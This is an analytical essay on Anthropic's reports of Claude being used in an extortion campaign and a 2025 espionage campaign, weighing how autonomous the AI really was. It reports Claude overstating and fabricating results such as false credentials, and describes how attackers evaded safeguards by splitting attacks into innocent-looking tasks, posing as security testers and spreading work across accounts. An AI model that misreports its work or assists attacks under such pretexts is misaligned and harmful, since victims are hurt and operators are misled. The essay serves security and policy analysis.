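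Anthropic worded this more cautiously in its website summary, writing that Claude "was allowed to make" these decisions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Claude made them "on its own", a stronger claim than either of Anthropic's. Anthropic later estimated what percentage of the work Claude had done in the espionage campaign, but it never gave an estimate for this one.

Klein made the strongest claim when he told the technology site The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the excerpt in OODA Loop's *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat*. He also said in the interview that a sophisticated attacker could now do alone, "with the assistance of agentic systems", what might once have taken a team.

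One of the investigators explained this view more fully in the video, saying it was "as if Claude was on keyboard" and the operator would "gently nudge" it. With some gentle steering, Claude would complete an operation against one victim and then go on to the next. By this account, a person took part throughout but did little.

Three months later, Anthropic wrote that in the extortion campaign "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". In the same report, it contrasted this with the espionage campaign, in which people had intervened much less often.

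Klein may have meant only that Claude worked on every stage of the attack, which could be true even if a person directed it. The investigators in the video also said that AI could "help" at "every step end to end". But it is difficult to see how the operator could have both gently nudged Claude and been very much in the loop. Anthropic did not acknowledge a change of view or cite new evidence about the operator's role.

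The company had a reason to stress different aspects of the extortion campaign in August and November. In August it was presenting the campaign as a new development in cybercrime. In November it used the campaign as a baseline, which made the espionage campaign look like an escalation. Both descriptions may be honest, but they are not measurements.

The details Anthropic published suggest something in between. Claude seems to have done most of the technical work within each stage, while the operator supplied the method and at least some of the access, asked for particular results and sometimes started the next stage. Whether that counts as end-to-end depends on how much human involvement the term allows. Klein's remark alone can't establish that it does, because his own company later described the campaign very differently.

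### Payments, failures and the operator's time

Anthropic's August report describes the extortion demands but does not say whether any victim paid. Gizmodo called the campaign the most profitable AI crime scheme to date and attributed this claim to Anthropic, but acknowledged that nobody knew how much the criminal had extorted or how many victims had paid. Even if all 17 organisations had paid $500,000 each, the total of $8.5 million would be far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

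Anthropic also did not publish how many attempts failed, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable the agent was. One of the simulated session summaries lists several "abandoned targets" but gives no reason why the operator or Claude gave up on them. Getting into 17 organisations out of 20 attacked would mean the agent was very reliable, while 17 out of 2,000 might mean it usually got stuck and succeeded only because scanning the internet produced so many easy opportunities.

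Anthropic did not publish how many hours the operator spent or how many instructions they gave, which is the most serious omission for judging Claude's autonomy. Someone working full time could perhaps keep up the campaign's pace of one victim every two days while watching Claude closely, so the pace alone does not show that Claude needed little supervision. If each victim took twenty minutes of attention, the operator could have attacked far more organisations, but at ten hours each they would already have been near their limit.

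Anthropic wrote that an individual would find such attacks harder and slower to carry out by hand, which is plausible, but it did not estimate the difference. In the video, one of the investigators said that Claude Code could break in, find the data and copy it before a human defender had time to review an alert. That describes how quickly the agent worked once it was running, but it is little evidence of how long the operator spent guiding it.

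Anthropic has given more detail about some later extortion cases. Its September 2026 report describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also copied login tokens, which can give access to an account without a password, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic said AI agents did nearly all of the work, although people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken across the cases in the report.

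## The espionage campaign reported in November 2025

Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. It published a percentage for Claude's share of the work and an account of who did what in each phase. Jacob Klein called the operation "the most autonomous misuse we've seen" in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, but the article covers what people contributed just as much.

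### Detection and targets

An automated system at Anthropic raised the alarm in mid-September 2025. The company's automated systems include classifiers and YARA rules (patterns that security analysts write to recognise malicious files). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that December that the alarm came within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). The attackers therefore had up to two weeks of undisturbed access, and may have had a shrinking number of accounts during the ten-day investigation that followed.

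When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham answered that the attackers had gone to great lengths to hide. They routed their traffic through a private network that disguised its origin, and they split the attack into pieces that each looked harmless. They also spread the pieces over many accounts, so an analyst looking at any one account would have seen only a fragment.

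The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. As many as four of the attempts succeeded, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic named none of the targets. It told the newspaper that the hackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

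Anthropic's claims about the later phases of an attack are based on about four networks, which limits what the case can show about those phases. Claude could look for weaknesses at all 30 organisations, but it could steal passwords, move between machines and copy data only where the attackers got in.

### The link to China

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* noted that the company did not explain the basis for this attribution at the time. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

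Klein and Graham later gave some reasons for the attribution. The attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and China's Ministry of State Security would have wanted to spy on their targets. They also worked Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and weekends off, and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, because several other countries share China's time zone. The infrastructure is probably better evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details, and Klein said there was more he could not disclose. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attackers' methods, describes the group more tentatively than Anthropic does, as "likely China nexus".

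Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would probably do better to build something in-house, away from an American company with a large security team. She suggested that this group wanted to be noticed.

The group's skill matters more to the question of autonomy than its nationality does. Its members could write complex software and hide their activity for a while, so the campaign doesn't show what a novice could have done with the same model.

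### The attack framework

Before attacking anyone, the group wrote a program that could run most of an intrusion by itself. Klein told CyberScoop that this program was the hardest part of the system and that people had to build it. To start an attack, an operator then entered a target and clicked a button.

The program divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning part of a network or checking whether a password worked. It gave each job to an instance of Claude, with a prompt that made the job look like a routine request. Claude ran mostly open-source tools through MCP servers, which the group had set up for tasks such as controlling a web browser, analysing code and sending commands to machines reserved for the attack. The program then collected the results, recorded the attack's progress, and used Claude's findings to write the next requests. When a phase was complete and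 an operator had given any necessary approval, the program started the next phase.

Dividing up the work also helped deceive Claude. If the group had attacked the garden wholesaler, it might have asked one instance only to list the services running on the remote-login server, and another only to test an administrator's password. Professional testers make such requests every day. The divided tasks and the operators' false claim that they worked for security firms kept Claude from recognizing that the tasks were parts of an attack.

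In its full report, Anthropic describes Claude's role in this system in two ways. In one paragraph, Claude is the "orchestration system" that breaks complex attacks into separate tasks for subagents. In the next, Claude is an "execution engine within a larger automated system", and "orchestration logic" tracks the attack, manages the move between phases and combines the results.

An orchestrator decides what to do next, while an execution engine carries out tasks it receives from other software. If Claude was mainly an execution engine, some of the autonomy that Anthropic reported should be attributed to code the attackers had written in advance.

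The first description is also hard to reconcile with the deception. To plan a whole attack, an instance of Claude would have had to know about all of it, but Anthropic says Claude worked without access to "the broader malicious context". In its blog post about the case, Anthropic says the attackers themselves broke the attacks into innocent-looking tasks. Both descriptions could be partly true. Perhaps one instance of Claude divided up the work within a phase, believing it to be a security test, while ordinary code kept the records and moved the attack along. Anthropic did not say which decisions the code made.

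A similar doubt applies to memory. Anthropic credits Claude with maintaining "persistent operational context" over several days, so that an interrupted attack could resume without anyone reconstructing what had happened. Claude doesn't remember earlier sessions unless something gives it the information again. The framework presumably did this with notes Claude wrote during the attack.

People had to build the framework only once and could then use it against 30 targets, so their work on it counts less against the claim of autonomy than it might seem to. Later attackers may not have to build one at all. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that publicly available programs reproduced much of the same scaffolding.

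### From choosing a target to stealing the data

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people did nearly everything. They chose the targets, entered them into the framework and persuaded Claude that it was taking part in a defensive test.

Claude did most of the second phase, reconnaissance. It catalogued each target's systems, studied how users logged in and noted possible weaknesses. It worked on several organisations at once, kept the information about each one separate, and listed hundreds of services across the targets. At one organisation the attackers broke into, it also mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable systems, such as databases. That must have happened after the break-in, so the numbered phases overlapped. Claude then sent its findings to an operator, and according to Klein it did not continue until the operator had reviewed them.

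In the third phase, Claude looked for a way in. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude scanned the target, found a flaw, researched how to exploit it, then wrote the exploit code and confirmed that it would work. It then wrote a report with its recommendations. The operator read the report and approved the attack, and Claude then broke in and began exploring the internal systems.

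Writing a working exploit for a particular target takes more skill than running a scanner. But Anthropic did not say that any of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers. The campaign applied known methods to many targets quickly, and Graham testified that it produced no fundamentally new techniques.

The fourth phase covered credential theft and lateral movement. Once the operators had authorised it, Claude collected passwords and digital certificates from the systems it could reach, tried them on other systems and worked out which systems each one gave access to. Anthropic is inconsistent about how closely people supervised this. In its overview, it says operators authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its account of the phase, it says they reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", which suggests that Claude could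 enter less sensitive ones without asking again.

Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. In Anthropic's second timed example, which comes from this phase, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out how it was organised, and extracted account details and scrambled passwords. It identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a new account so the attackers could return. Then it downloaded the results, sorted them by their value to an intelligence service and summarised them. The operator reviewed the findings only at the end and approved what Anthropic calls the "final exfiltration targets".

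Claude had already created the hidden account and downloaded the data when the operator gave approval, so what the operator could still prevent depends on where the data was. Anthropic says that the download went to a "local system" but not whose. In MITRE ATT&CK's interpretation, Claude gathered the data in one place before sending it out of the network, which means the operator could still have stopped the theft. If the data was already on the attackers' own machine, the operator was only deciding what to keep.

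The sixth phase was documentation, which Claude did without supervision. Throughout the campaign it kept organised files on the systems it had found, the passwords it had stolen and the methods that had worked, so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The published account does not cover what those teams did, including any use of the stolen material, which is the last attack stage. Claude had helped with that stage in the extortion campaign.

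The two timed examples suggest that one operator could supervise several jobs at once. Even with the shortest time Anthropic gives for Claude and the longest it gives for the human, each job would have kept the operator busy for about one minute in seven, so one person could have run about seven at once. But Anthropic did not say whether the examples were typical, and the times exclude building the framework and choosing the targets.

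### The approval points

Anthropic reports that the attack waited for a human operator to approve three steps: the shift from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to move through the network, and the final decision about which data to take and keep.

In its blog post, Anthropic puts the number of critical decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign. The choice of target may be one of the others, and some approvals may have come up more than once. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's diagram of the attack shows at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. It's unclear what Anthropic means by a "hacking campaign". If it means the attack on one organisation, 30 targets would have required up to 180 decisions, though probably far fewer, since most of the attacks failed early.

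Klein gave The Wall Street Journal examples of what the operators said at these points. In some, the operator simply gave Claude permission to continue or ordered it to stop. In another, the operator told Claude that something didn't look right and asked whether it was sure. That operator was judging the quality of the work, which takes more knowledge than simply telling Claude to continue or stop.

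Anthropic's descriptions differ in how much weight they give these interventions. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Klein told CyberScoop that the company had described the attack as "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because the attackers still needed a human operator. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" a person at several decision points. He said that the models requested approval before continuing, but did not explain whether this was because the attackers had designed the framework that way or because Claude would have failed without help. The reason affects how much the approvals count against Claude's autonomy.

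### The 80 to 90 percent estimate

According to Anthropic, Claude carried out about 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently, and the human operators contributed an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Anthropic did not publish its calculation, and it did not always use the 80 to 90 percent figure to describe the same thing. In the blog post, the figure is a share of "the campaign", while Graham gave it as a share of the campaign's tasks.

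Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that, as a preliminary estimate, Claude had done the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. Klein also thought the work would have taken about ten people. This estimate may be more useful than the percentage for judging whether a model removes a bottleneck, because it describes how much more one operator could do. But it's a guess about how a human team would have done the same job, and Anthropic did not say how it arrived at the number.

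Anthropic cites the campaign's "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" as evidence for the percentage. It says the tempo, which peaked at several requests per second, "proves" the attackers were using an autonomous model rather than an interactive assistant.

The speed of the requests shows that nobody was typing or approving each one. It is weaker evidence of how much Claude decided for itself, since a conventional scanner also sends requests faster than a person can. A count of requests might also mislead readers about who did the difficult work, because a few seconds of scanning could produce more requests than an hour of careful analysis.

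Anthropic's original blog post wrongly gave the request rate as thousands per second. On 14 November, the day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which matches the full report. The first figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. Anthropic's argument still holds, because the true rate was too fast for a person, but the error affected one of the few measurements the company had offered in support of its estimate.

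Anthropic also reports that Claude took in far more data than it produced as text, and infers from this that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read. That is plausible for the fifth phase, but summarising any long document produces the same imbalance, and Claude did write summaries for the operators. The imbalance is good evidence that Claude read the stolen data, but it is little help in judging how closely people directed Claude.

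### Overstated and fabricated results

The main weakness Anthropic found in Claude's work was that the operators could not trust it. According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It listed passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not, so people had to review the results.

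Anthropic did not publish an error rate. It wrote in its blog post that Claude "occasionally" invented credentials or mistook public information for secrets, while Graham told Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated". In both of its publications, Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

How serious an obstacle these mistakes were depends on how hard they were to catch. A false password is easy to catch because the login fails, and the framework could have tested for that without human help. A claim that a document is secret and valuable is harder to check, because someone has to know what is already public and what the intelligence service wants. A spy who relies on a false claim may not find out for months.

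Anthropic says the attackers had to validate "all claimed results" carefully, but in its timed examples the operator spent as little as two minutes reviewing hours of work. Perhaps the operators checked less carefully than they should have, or the examples leave out some of the checking. The operators may also have done some checking outside Claude, for instance by trying a password themselves, in which case Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the work would be too low.

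## The case that the campaigns crossed an autonomy threshold

Three days after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, the security practitioner Jason Rebholz (2025) wrote in *The Turning Point* that "we just crossed a threshold". He accepted that people had chosen the targets and approved the main steps, and he called the result "semi-autonomous hacking". He was impressed because every phase of such an attack had previously needed a human operator to carry it out.

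Rebholz used the word "threshold" in its everyday sense and didn't compare the campaign with OpenAI's High level or any other. Many people who shared his alarm claimed only that something new had happened, which doesn't by itself show that the campaign crossed a capability threshold.

### Who claimed what

A few people said outright that AI had automated whole attacks. *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, a post in the newsletter Digital Spirits, came closest to OpenAI's wording. It concluded that Claude could automate attacks "end-to-end", apparently against several targets at once, and said that the number of attacks might increase massively. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, made a similar claim about the extortion campaign, saying that the criminal had used Claude "to automate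 the entire cyberattack process". Representative Josh Brecheen told the House Committee on Homeland Security in December 2025 that complex attacks now needed "little to no human interaction". The committee's announcement of the hearing, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), had been more cautious, calling the operation "partially autonomous".

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a November 2025 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, said this campaign appeared to be the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously conducting multi-step attacks on well-defended targets in the real world. Until then, according to the memo, researchers had managed multi-stage attacks only on simulated networks. But the memo also described the attackers' agent as "semi-autonomous" and said Claude Code could not conduct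 autonomous operations alone. A later IAPS report, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, treated AI systems that run entire campaigns by themselves as a future development.

Teddy Nemeroff called the espionage campaign "a major escalation" in *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* (Just Security, January 2026). He thought the tools were fairly unsophisticated and that any resourceful adversary could do the same, but he considered the pace new because no human team could match it. A later Just Security article, drawing on the second IAPS report, went further and described the campaign as "planned and executed primarily by an AI system". That description is hard to accept as it stands, because people had picked the targets and built the attack framework.

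Anthropic's claims fall between these. Logan Graham told Congress that cybersecurity had reached "an inflection point", but he also called the campaign "one data point on a trendline" and listed its limitations. The security company Irregular wrote in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that the model "quietly runs most of the intrusion end to end", which leaves unclear whether it ran the whole intrusion. Jeff Sims, a data scientist at the security firm Infoblox, saw a definite advance towards autonomous attackers. He said in AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* that human reasoning still controlled the key decisions, but he expected machines to take those over soon.

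Together, IAPS's memo, Nemeroff's article and Graham's testimony contain most of what someone would need to argue that Claude had reached a level like OpenAI's High, though none of them compares the campaign with the text of any safety framework.

### The argument from removed bottlenecks

OpenAI's High level depends on whether a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. According to IAPS, the bottleneck had largely been labour, because operators can spend hours or days on an operation and the slowest stages hold back the whole campaign. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, similarly said that the need for skill and resources had mostly confined the most advanced attacks to nation-states, and that AI was "collapsing the time, cost, and skill required".

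On this argument, a model did a large part of this skilled work in both campaigns. Anthropic concluded from the extortion campaign that a single operator could have the impact of a criminal team. Graham's comparison with a ten-person team supports the same point for the espionage campaign.

Such a saving would matter to a group like the one Anthropic identified, Nemeroff wrote in Just Security, because many Chinese state-linked hacking groups operate like businesses. They attack organisations broadly, take data where they can, and sell it to government and commercial customers. For such a business, a handful of successes in 30 attempts is acceptable if the attempts are cheap. The espionage campaign's low success rate therefore counts less against this argument than it might seem to.

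In his spoken testimony, Graham said the group had automated 80 to 90 percent "of the work that previously required humans to do". If that refers to working time, each target took between a tenth and a fifth of the human labour it used to, so the same staff could attack five to ten times as many targets. By the same calculation, automating half the work would only double the number of targets, and automating 99 percent would multiply it by a hundred. The calculation fails if the percentage measures something other than labour, such as the number of commands.

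Approval points reduce this gain only slightly if they are as brief as Anthropic's examples suggest, because one operator can oversee several attacks. IAPS described this as a shift "from operators to supervisors". The need to keep a skilled person at the keyboard throughout an attack used to limit the group, but a supervisor doesn't have to stay there the whole time.

But the operators also had to check whether Claude's claims were true. Irregular, which otherwise accepts most of this argument, thought this checking slowed the campaign. Nobody outside the group knows how long the checking took. If the operators spent two hours verifying passwords and documents for every ten minutes of approvals, most of the gain could disappear.

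Experts also had to build the attack framework, but supporters can reply that other attackers may not need experts. In September 2026 Anthropic described several later campaigns that support this reply. A hacktivist with stolen API keys (codes that let a program use a paid service) and various criminals working for money had sustained attacks on several victims. Anthropic judged that each campaign would have taken many skilled operators only a year earlier.

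The same report gives an example of how little routine work a state group may now need to do. A Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations used AI agents to register domain names, set up phishing and watch for successful break-ins. Other agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, when they did, rewrote the malware until it passed undetected. According to Anthropic, the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

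These later cases are weaker evidence about the models of 2025, because Anthropic had released new ones by then. But they make it less likely that the labour saving was unique to one well-funded Chinese group.

### Applying the four elements

People who think the campaigns crossed an autonomy threshold can point to evidence about how much of the work was automated and how involved humans were, but they have to assume much more about how well defended the targets were and how much harm the campaigns did.

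| Element | Extortion campaign | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | Treated as met: Claude worked on every stage, from scanning to ransom notes | Treated as met: Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work |
| Human involvement | Treated as met: the operator only steered, though Anthropic later said people were "very much in the loop" | Treated as met: operators chose targets and gave brief approvals |
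| Hardness of target | Assumed, or set aside as unnecessary | Assumed from the kinds of organisation attacked |
| Harm | Assumed: many such attacks would add up to severe harm | Assumed: many such attacks would add up to severe harm |

The espionage campaign looks like the better case on target hardness, because large technology companies and government agencies usually take security seriously. IAPS described the targets as "well-defended", but weakened that description later in the same memo by writing that the attackers had used AI to exploit existing gaps, "such as unpatched systems or default passwords". The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a company can have good defences overall and still neglect one server. However, nobody has shown that the networks where Claude succeeded were reasonably hardened.

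Supporters can avoid the problem by relying on OpenAI's bottleneck test, which doesn't itself mention the target's defences. This helps their case most for the extortion campaign, whose operator looked for weak points.

The extortion campaign fits Google DeepMind's February 2025 autonomy level even better. That level covered attacks on weakly defended organisations and was still in force when Anthropic reported the campaign. To argue that the campaign met it, one would need to show only that Claude had made the attacks much cheaper. Anthropic's comparison with a whole criminal team suggests that it had, although the company published no costs. Google DeepMind applied the level only to its own models, so meeting it would not have required anyone to act on Claude.

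The argument about harm depends on there being many attackers. The extortionist reached about 17 organisations in a month, by Anthropic's account. At that rate, and with losses of $1 million per victim, almost 1,000 such attackers would have to work for a year to cause $200 billion in damage, or nearly 3,000 if the 17 attacks took three months. Those numbers are conceivable for a worldwide criminal industry, but the argument then rests on a prediction about how far the method will spread and how many victims each attacker can handle. The damage from espionage is harder to estimate in dollars, since a stolen design may be worth nothing or may change the outcome of a war.

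### Real attacks as a lower bound

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do for a determined attacker, but a campaign shows only what one group managed to do with it. Attackers with better scaffolding, more money or more patience might have got more out of the same model. OpenAI likewise treats the results of its own tests as a lower bound on capability.

The conditions of the espionage campaign make this plausible. The group had to hide the purpose of the attack from Claude. An attacker with a copy of an equally capable model and no safeguards could have stated the purpose openly, which would probably have helped the model plan. The group also lost accounts once Anthropic started investigating. It relied on ordinary open-source tools, which suggested to Anthropic that the ability to attack increasingly comes from combining common tools rather than inventing new ones. If so, it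 may have been possible to combine them much better than the group did.

RAND, an American research organisation, found that the way people use a model can matter a great deal. In an earlier study, it gave people AI help with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The help made no statistically significant difference, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND reported that Claude Code solved each of the same challenges in less than an hour with little guidance, at a total cost of under $20. The second test used newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which may explain some of the improvement, but a test of people chatting with an AI model can clearly miss what an agent would do.

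Tests of longer attacks give uncertain support to the same conclusion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a realistic simulation of an attack on a company. The best public models completed more than half of it, up from almost nothing 18 months earlier, but none finished. Yet attackers had already used a model released in 2025 to take data from real organisations. Either the simulation understated what models could do when skilled people used them, or the attackers' success depended on human help and on having 30 targets to choose from.

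The second explanation exposes the main weakness of the lower-bound argument. The campaign gives a lower bound only for what Claude, the scaffolding and the operators can do together, because the operators never let Claude work without them. If a threshold requires an attack without human involvement, the campaign is at most a reason to suspect that the model might manage one.

It is also uncertain how far the limit of Claude's ability lay above what the attackers achieved. Graham described them as sophisticated and well resourced, and they had strong reasons to get as much from Claude as they could. A typical criminal would probably have done worse, so a large amount of unused ability is less plausible here than it would be with an amateur attacker.

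Tests of newer models have since reduced some of the doubt about what AI can do alone. By July 2026, the strongest American models completed a 32-step simulated intrusion in six or seven out of ten attempts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A human expert would need about 20 hours. The simulated network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The results seem to support the predictions made in 2025, but they don't show what Claude could do when the spies were using it.

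### Whether automating most of an attack is enough

The argument depends most on how one reads "automating". OpenAI gives automating end-to-end operations as an example of a High capability, but people did part of the work in both campaigns. Supporters therefore have to argue that a model can automate an operation without doing all of it.

Rebholz answered the objection by comparing the attack to a factory. A factory that makes thousands of items an hour still needs people to build and maintain it, he wrote, and an attack that is 90 percent automated is still "a massive leap forward". Most people would call such a factory automated. Anthropic used "autonomously" in a similar sense when it described the spies' framework as a system that could "autonomously compromise a chosen target with little human involvement".

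OpenAI's text gives this reading some support, because only the Critical level mentions acting "without human intervention". If one person can do the work of ten, the bottleneck has arguably been removed even if that person still has to approve some steps. A supporter might add that the approvals don't prove Claude needed them. Spies have good reasons to keep control of an attack on a foreign government even when the software could continue without their approval.

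However, Rebholz and IAPS, who support this view, both wrote "semi-autonomous", a term few people would use for something automated from end to end. *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, TechInformed's coverage of the International AI Safety Report, distinguishes between helping at many steps of an attack and reliably executing the whole sequence. Under that distinction, a model that does nine-tenths of the work but can't complete the rest has not automated the operation, however much time it saves.

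The factory comparison also fits the approvals better than the checking. Factory workers may inspect a sample of what the machines produce, but they seldom have to check whether the products exist. The spies had to check whether the passwords and discoveries Claude reported were real. If most of its results needed a person to verify them, running more instances of Claude would mainly have added to the reports waiting for that person.

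## The case that the autonomy figures were overstated

Many security specialists doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic reported. Within four days of the disclosure on 13 November 2025, critics had called the account of the espionage campaign unverifiable, unsurprising, implausible and self-serving. News coverage often treated these complaints as one, although they lead to different conclusions. An estimate that nobody can check may still be correct, and an old technique can still save an attacker a lot of work.

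The critics focused on the espionage campaign, for which Anthropic had published a percentage. Most of them worked from the same 14-page report as the people who found it convincing, and had no more access to Claude's logs. They could point out gaps in the evidence and compare the account with their own experience of AI tools, but they had no data to make a better estimate.

### Missing indicators and missing logs

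Published reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, traces that other organisations can look for in their own networks. These can be internet addresses the attackers used, domain names they registered, or hashes (short codes computed from malicious files that identify them). If investigators had published the addresses used in the garden wholesaler robbery, other companies could have searched their logs for them.

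Anthropic published no indicators for the espionage campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn the next day that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne made the same complaint in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), pointing out that CISA and its foreign counterparts had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state-sponsored spying. Without indicators for this campaign, he wrote, organisations couldn't tell whether the group had attacked them too.

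An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn thought Anthropic's report "smells like bullshit" and listed further gaps in it, which The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes at length. Djnn wanted to know which tools the attackers had used, what information they had taken, who was at risk, and how a security team could recognise an AI agent in its network. Anthropic had described the types of tool, such as network scanners and password crackers, but had not named any.

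Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations it had agreements with, but had not wanted to share them publicly. Logan Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the partners included other leading AI developers.

Sharing indicators privately does little to help a hospital or small manufacturer outside the groups that receive them, but there are plausible reasons for it. Technical details can reveal who the victims are, and attackers can learn from a public list which of their machines investigators have found. Some indicators might also have been little use, because the group relied on open-source tools that legitimate testers use too.

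Indicators would have helped defenders more than they would have helped anyone trying to check the 80 to 90 percent figure. An internet address can help show that an attack took place, but not whether Claude or a person chose the next machine to attack. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which did publish indicators. Volexity concluded with high confidence that a group believed to be linked to China was using language models. It still had to infer this from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, and it acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic could better judge the AI's role because it could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do.

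The best evidence would therefore come from Anthropic's own records. Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, said he would like to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but wrote that outsiders still didn't know where the model had hallucinated, "how often humans had to intervene", or how reliable its output was. She wanted prompts, code samples and examples of failures.

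Confidentiality is a weaker defence against Easterly's request. Publishing the prompts could teach other people how to deceive Claude, and publishing full logs would expose the victims' systems. But without naming anyone, Anthropic could have published how many tasks Claude attempted in each phase, how many failed, and how many instructions the operators gave. It could also have explained what it counted, or let an outside researcher check a sample.

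Most of what Anthropic published, such as the request rate and the two timed examples, would look much the same if Claude's true share had been 60 percent. However, the missing evidence doesn't show that Anthropic's figure is too high.

### Confirmation from outside Anthropic

Politicians soon treated Anthropic's account as established. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) attributed the facts to Anthropic's report when it invited the company to testify. But at the hearing three weeks later, Representative Seth Magaziner said, without attributing the claim to Anthropic, that the Chinese government had just launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States.

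The two other witnesses who discussed the case also relied on Anthropic's account and offered no evidence of their own. Royal Hansen, who is responsible for security engineering at Google, referred to the attack "described by Anthropic", and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited Anthropic's report.

Graham testified under oath, which makes lying riskier, but he was repeating his own company's estimate. He also said little about what the government knew. Representative Dale Strong asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, and Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics. When Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the department had worked with Anthropic, Graham offered to follow up later. These answers don't cast much doubt on Anthropic's statement that it notified the authorities, because Graham's team tests models and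 other staff may have dealt with the government, but they provided no official confirmation either.

The Chinese government denied responsibility for the campaign, which is a separate question from how much of the work Claude did. A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

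Nobody can properly check the percentage of the work that Anthropic attributed to Claude without access to Anthropic's records. A victim that came forward could probably confirm only the break-in and the theft, not how much of the work Claude did. If another AI developer found that the same group had used its models too, that would support Anthropic's claim that the group existed, but it could also mean that Claude did a smaller share of the whole operation than Anthropic believed.

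Anthropic has since become more open with indicators. Its September 2026 report published them for several newer cases, including internet addresses and domains the attackers used, Telegram groups, and places where they sent stolen data. It also named some of the malware and one of the public attack programs, PentAGI. For the Russian espionage operation, it referred readers to a July 2026 Microsoft report describing the same method of stealing data and delivering malware, but did not cite Microsoft as evidence of how much the AI had done.

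The report's section on cyberattacks contains no indicators for the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic now describes the campaign as "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds less certain than the "high confidence" it expressed in November 2025. This may just be looser wording.

Some of the new cases include the kind of numbers that were missing in 2025. For example, a French-speaking hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. But Anthropic still does not count human instructions, or explain how it concluded that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one data theft. It has done much more to give defenders the indicators they wanted than to show sceptics how it measures autonomy.

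### Known tools and new orchestration

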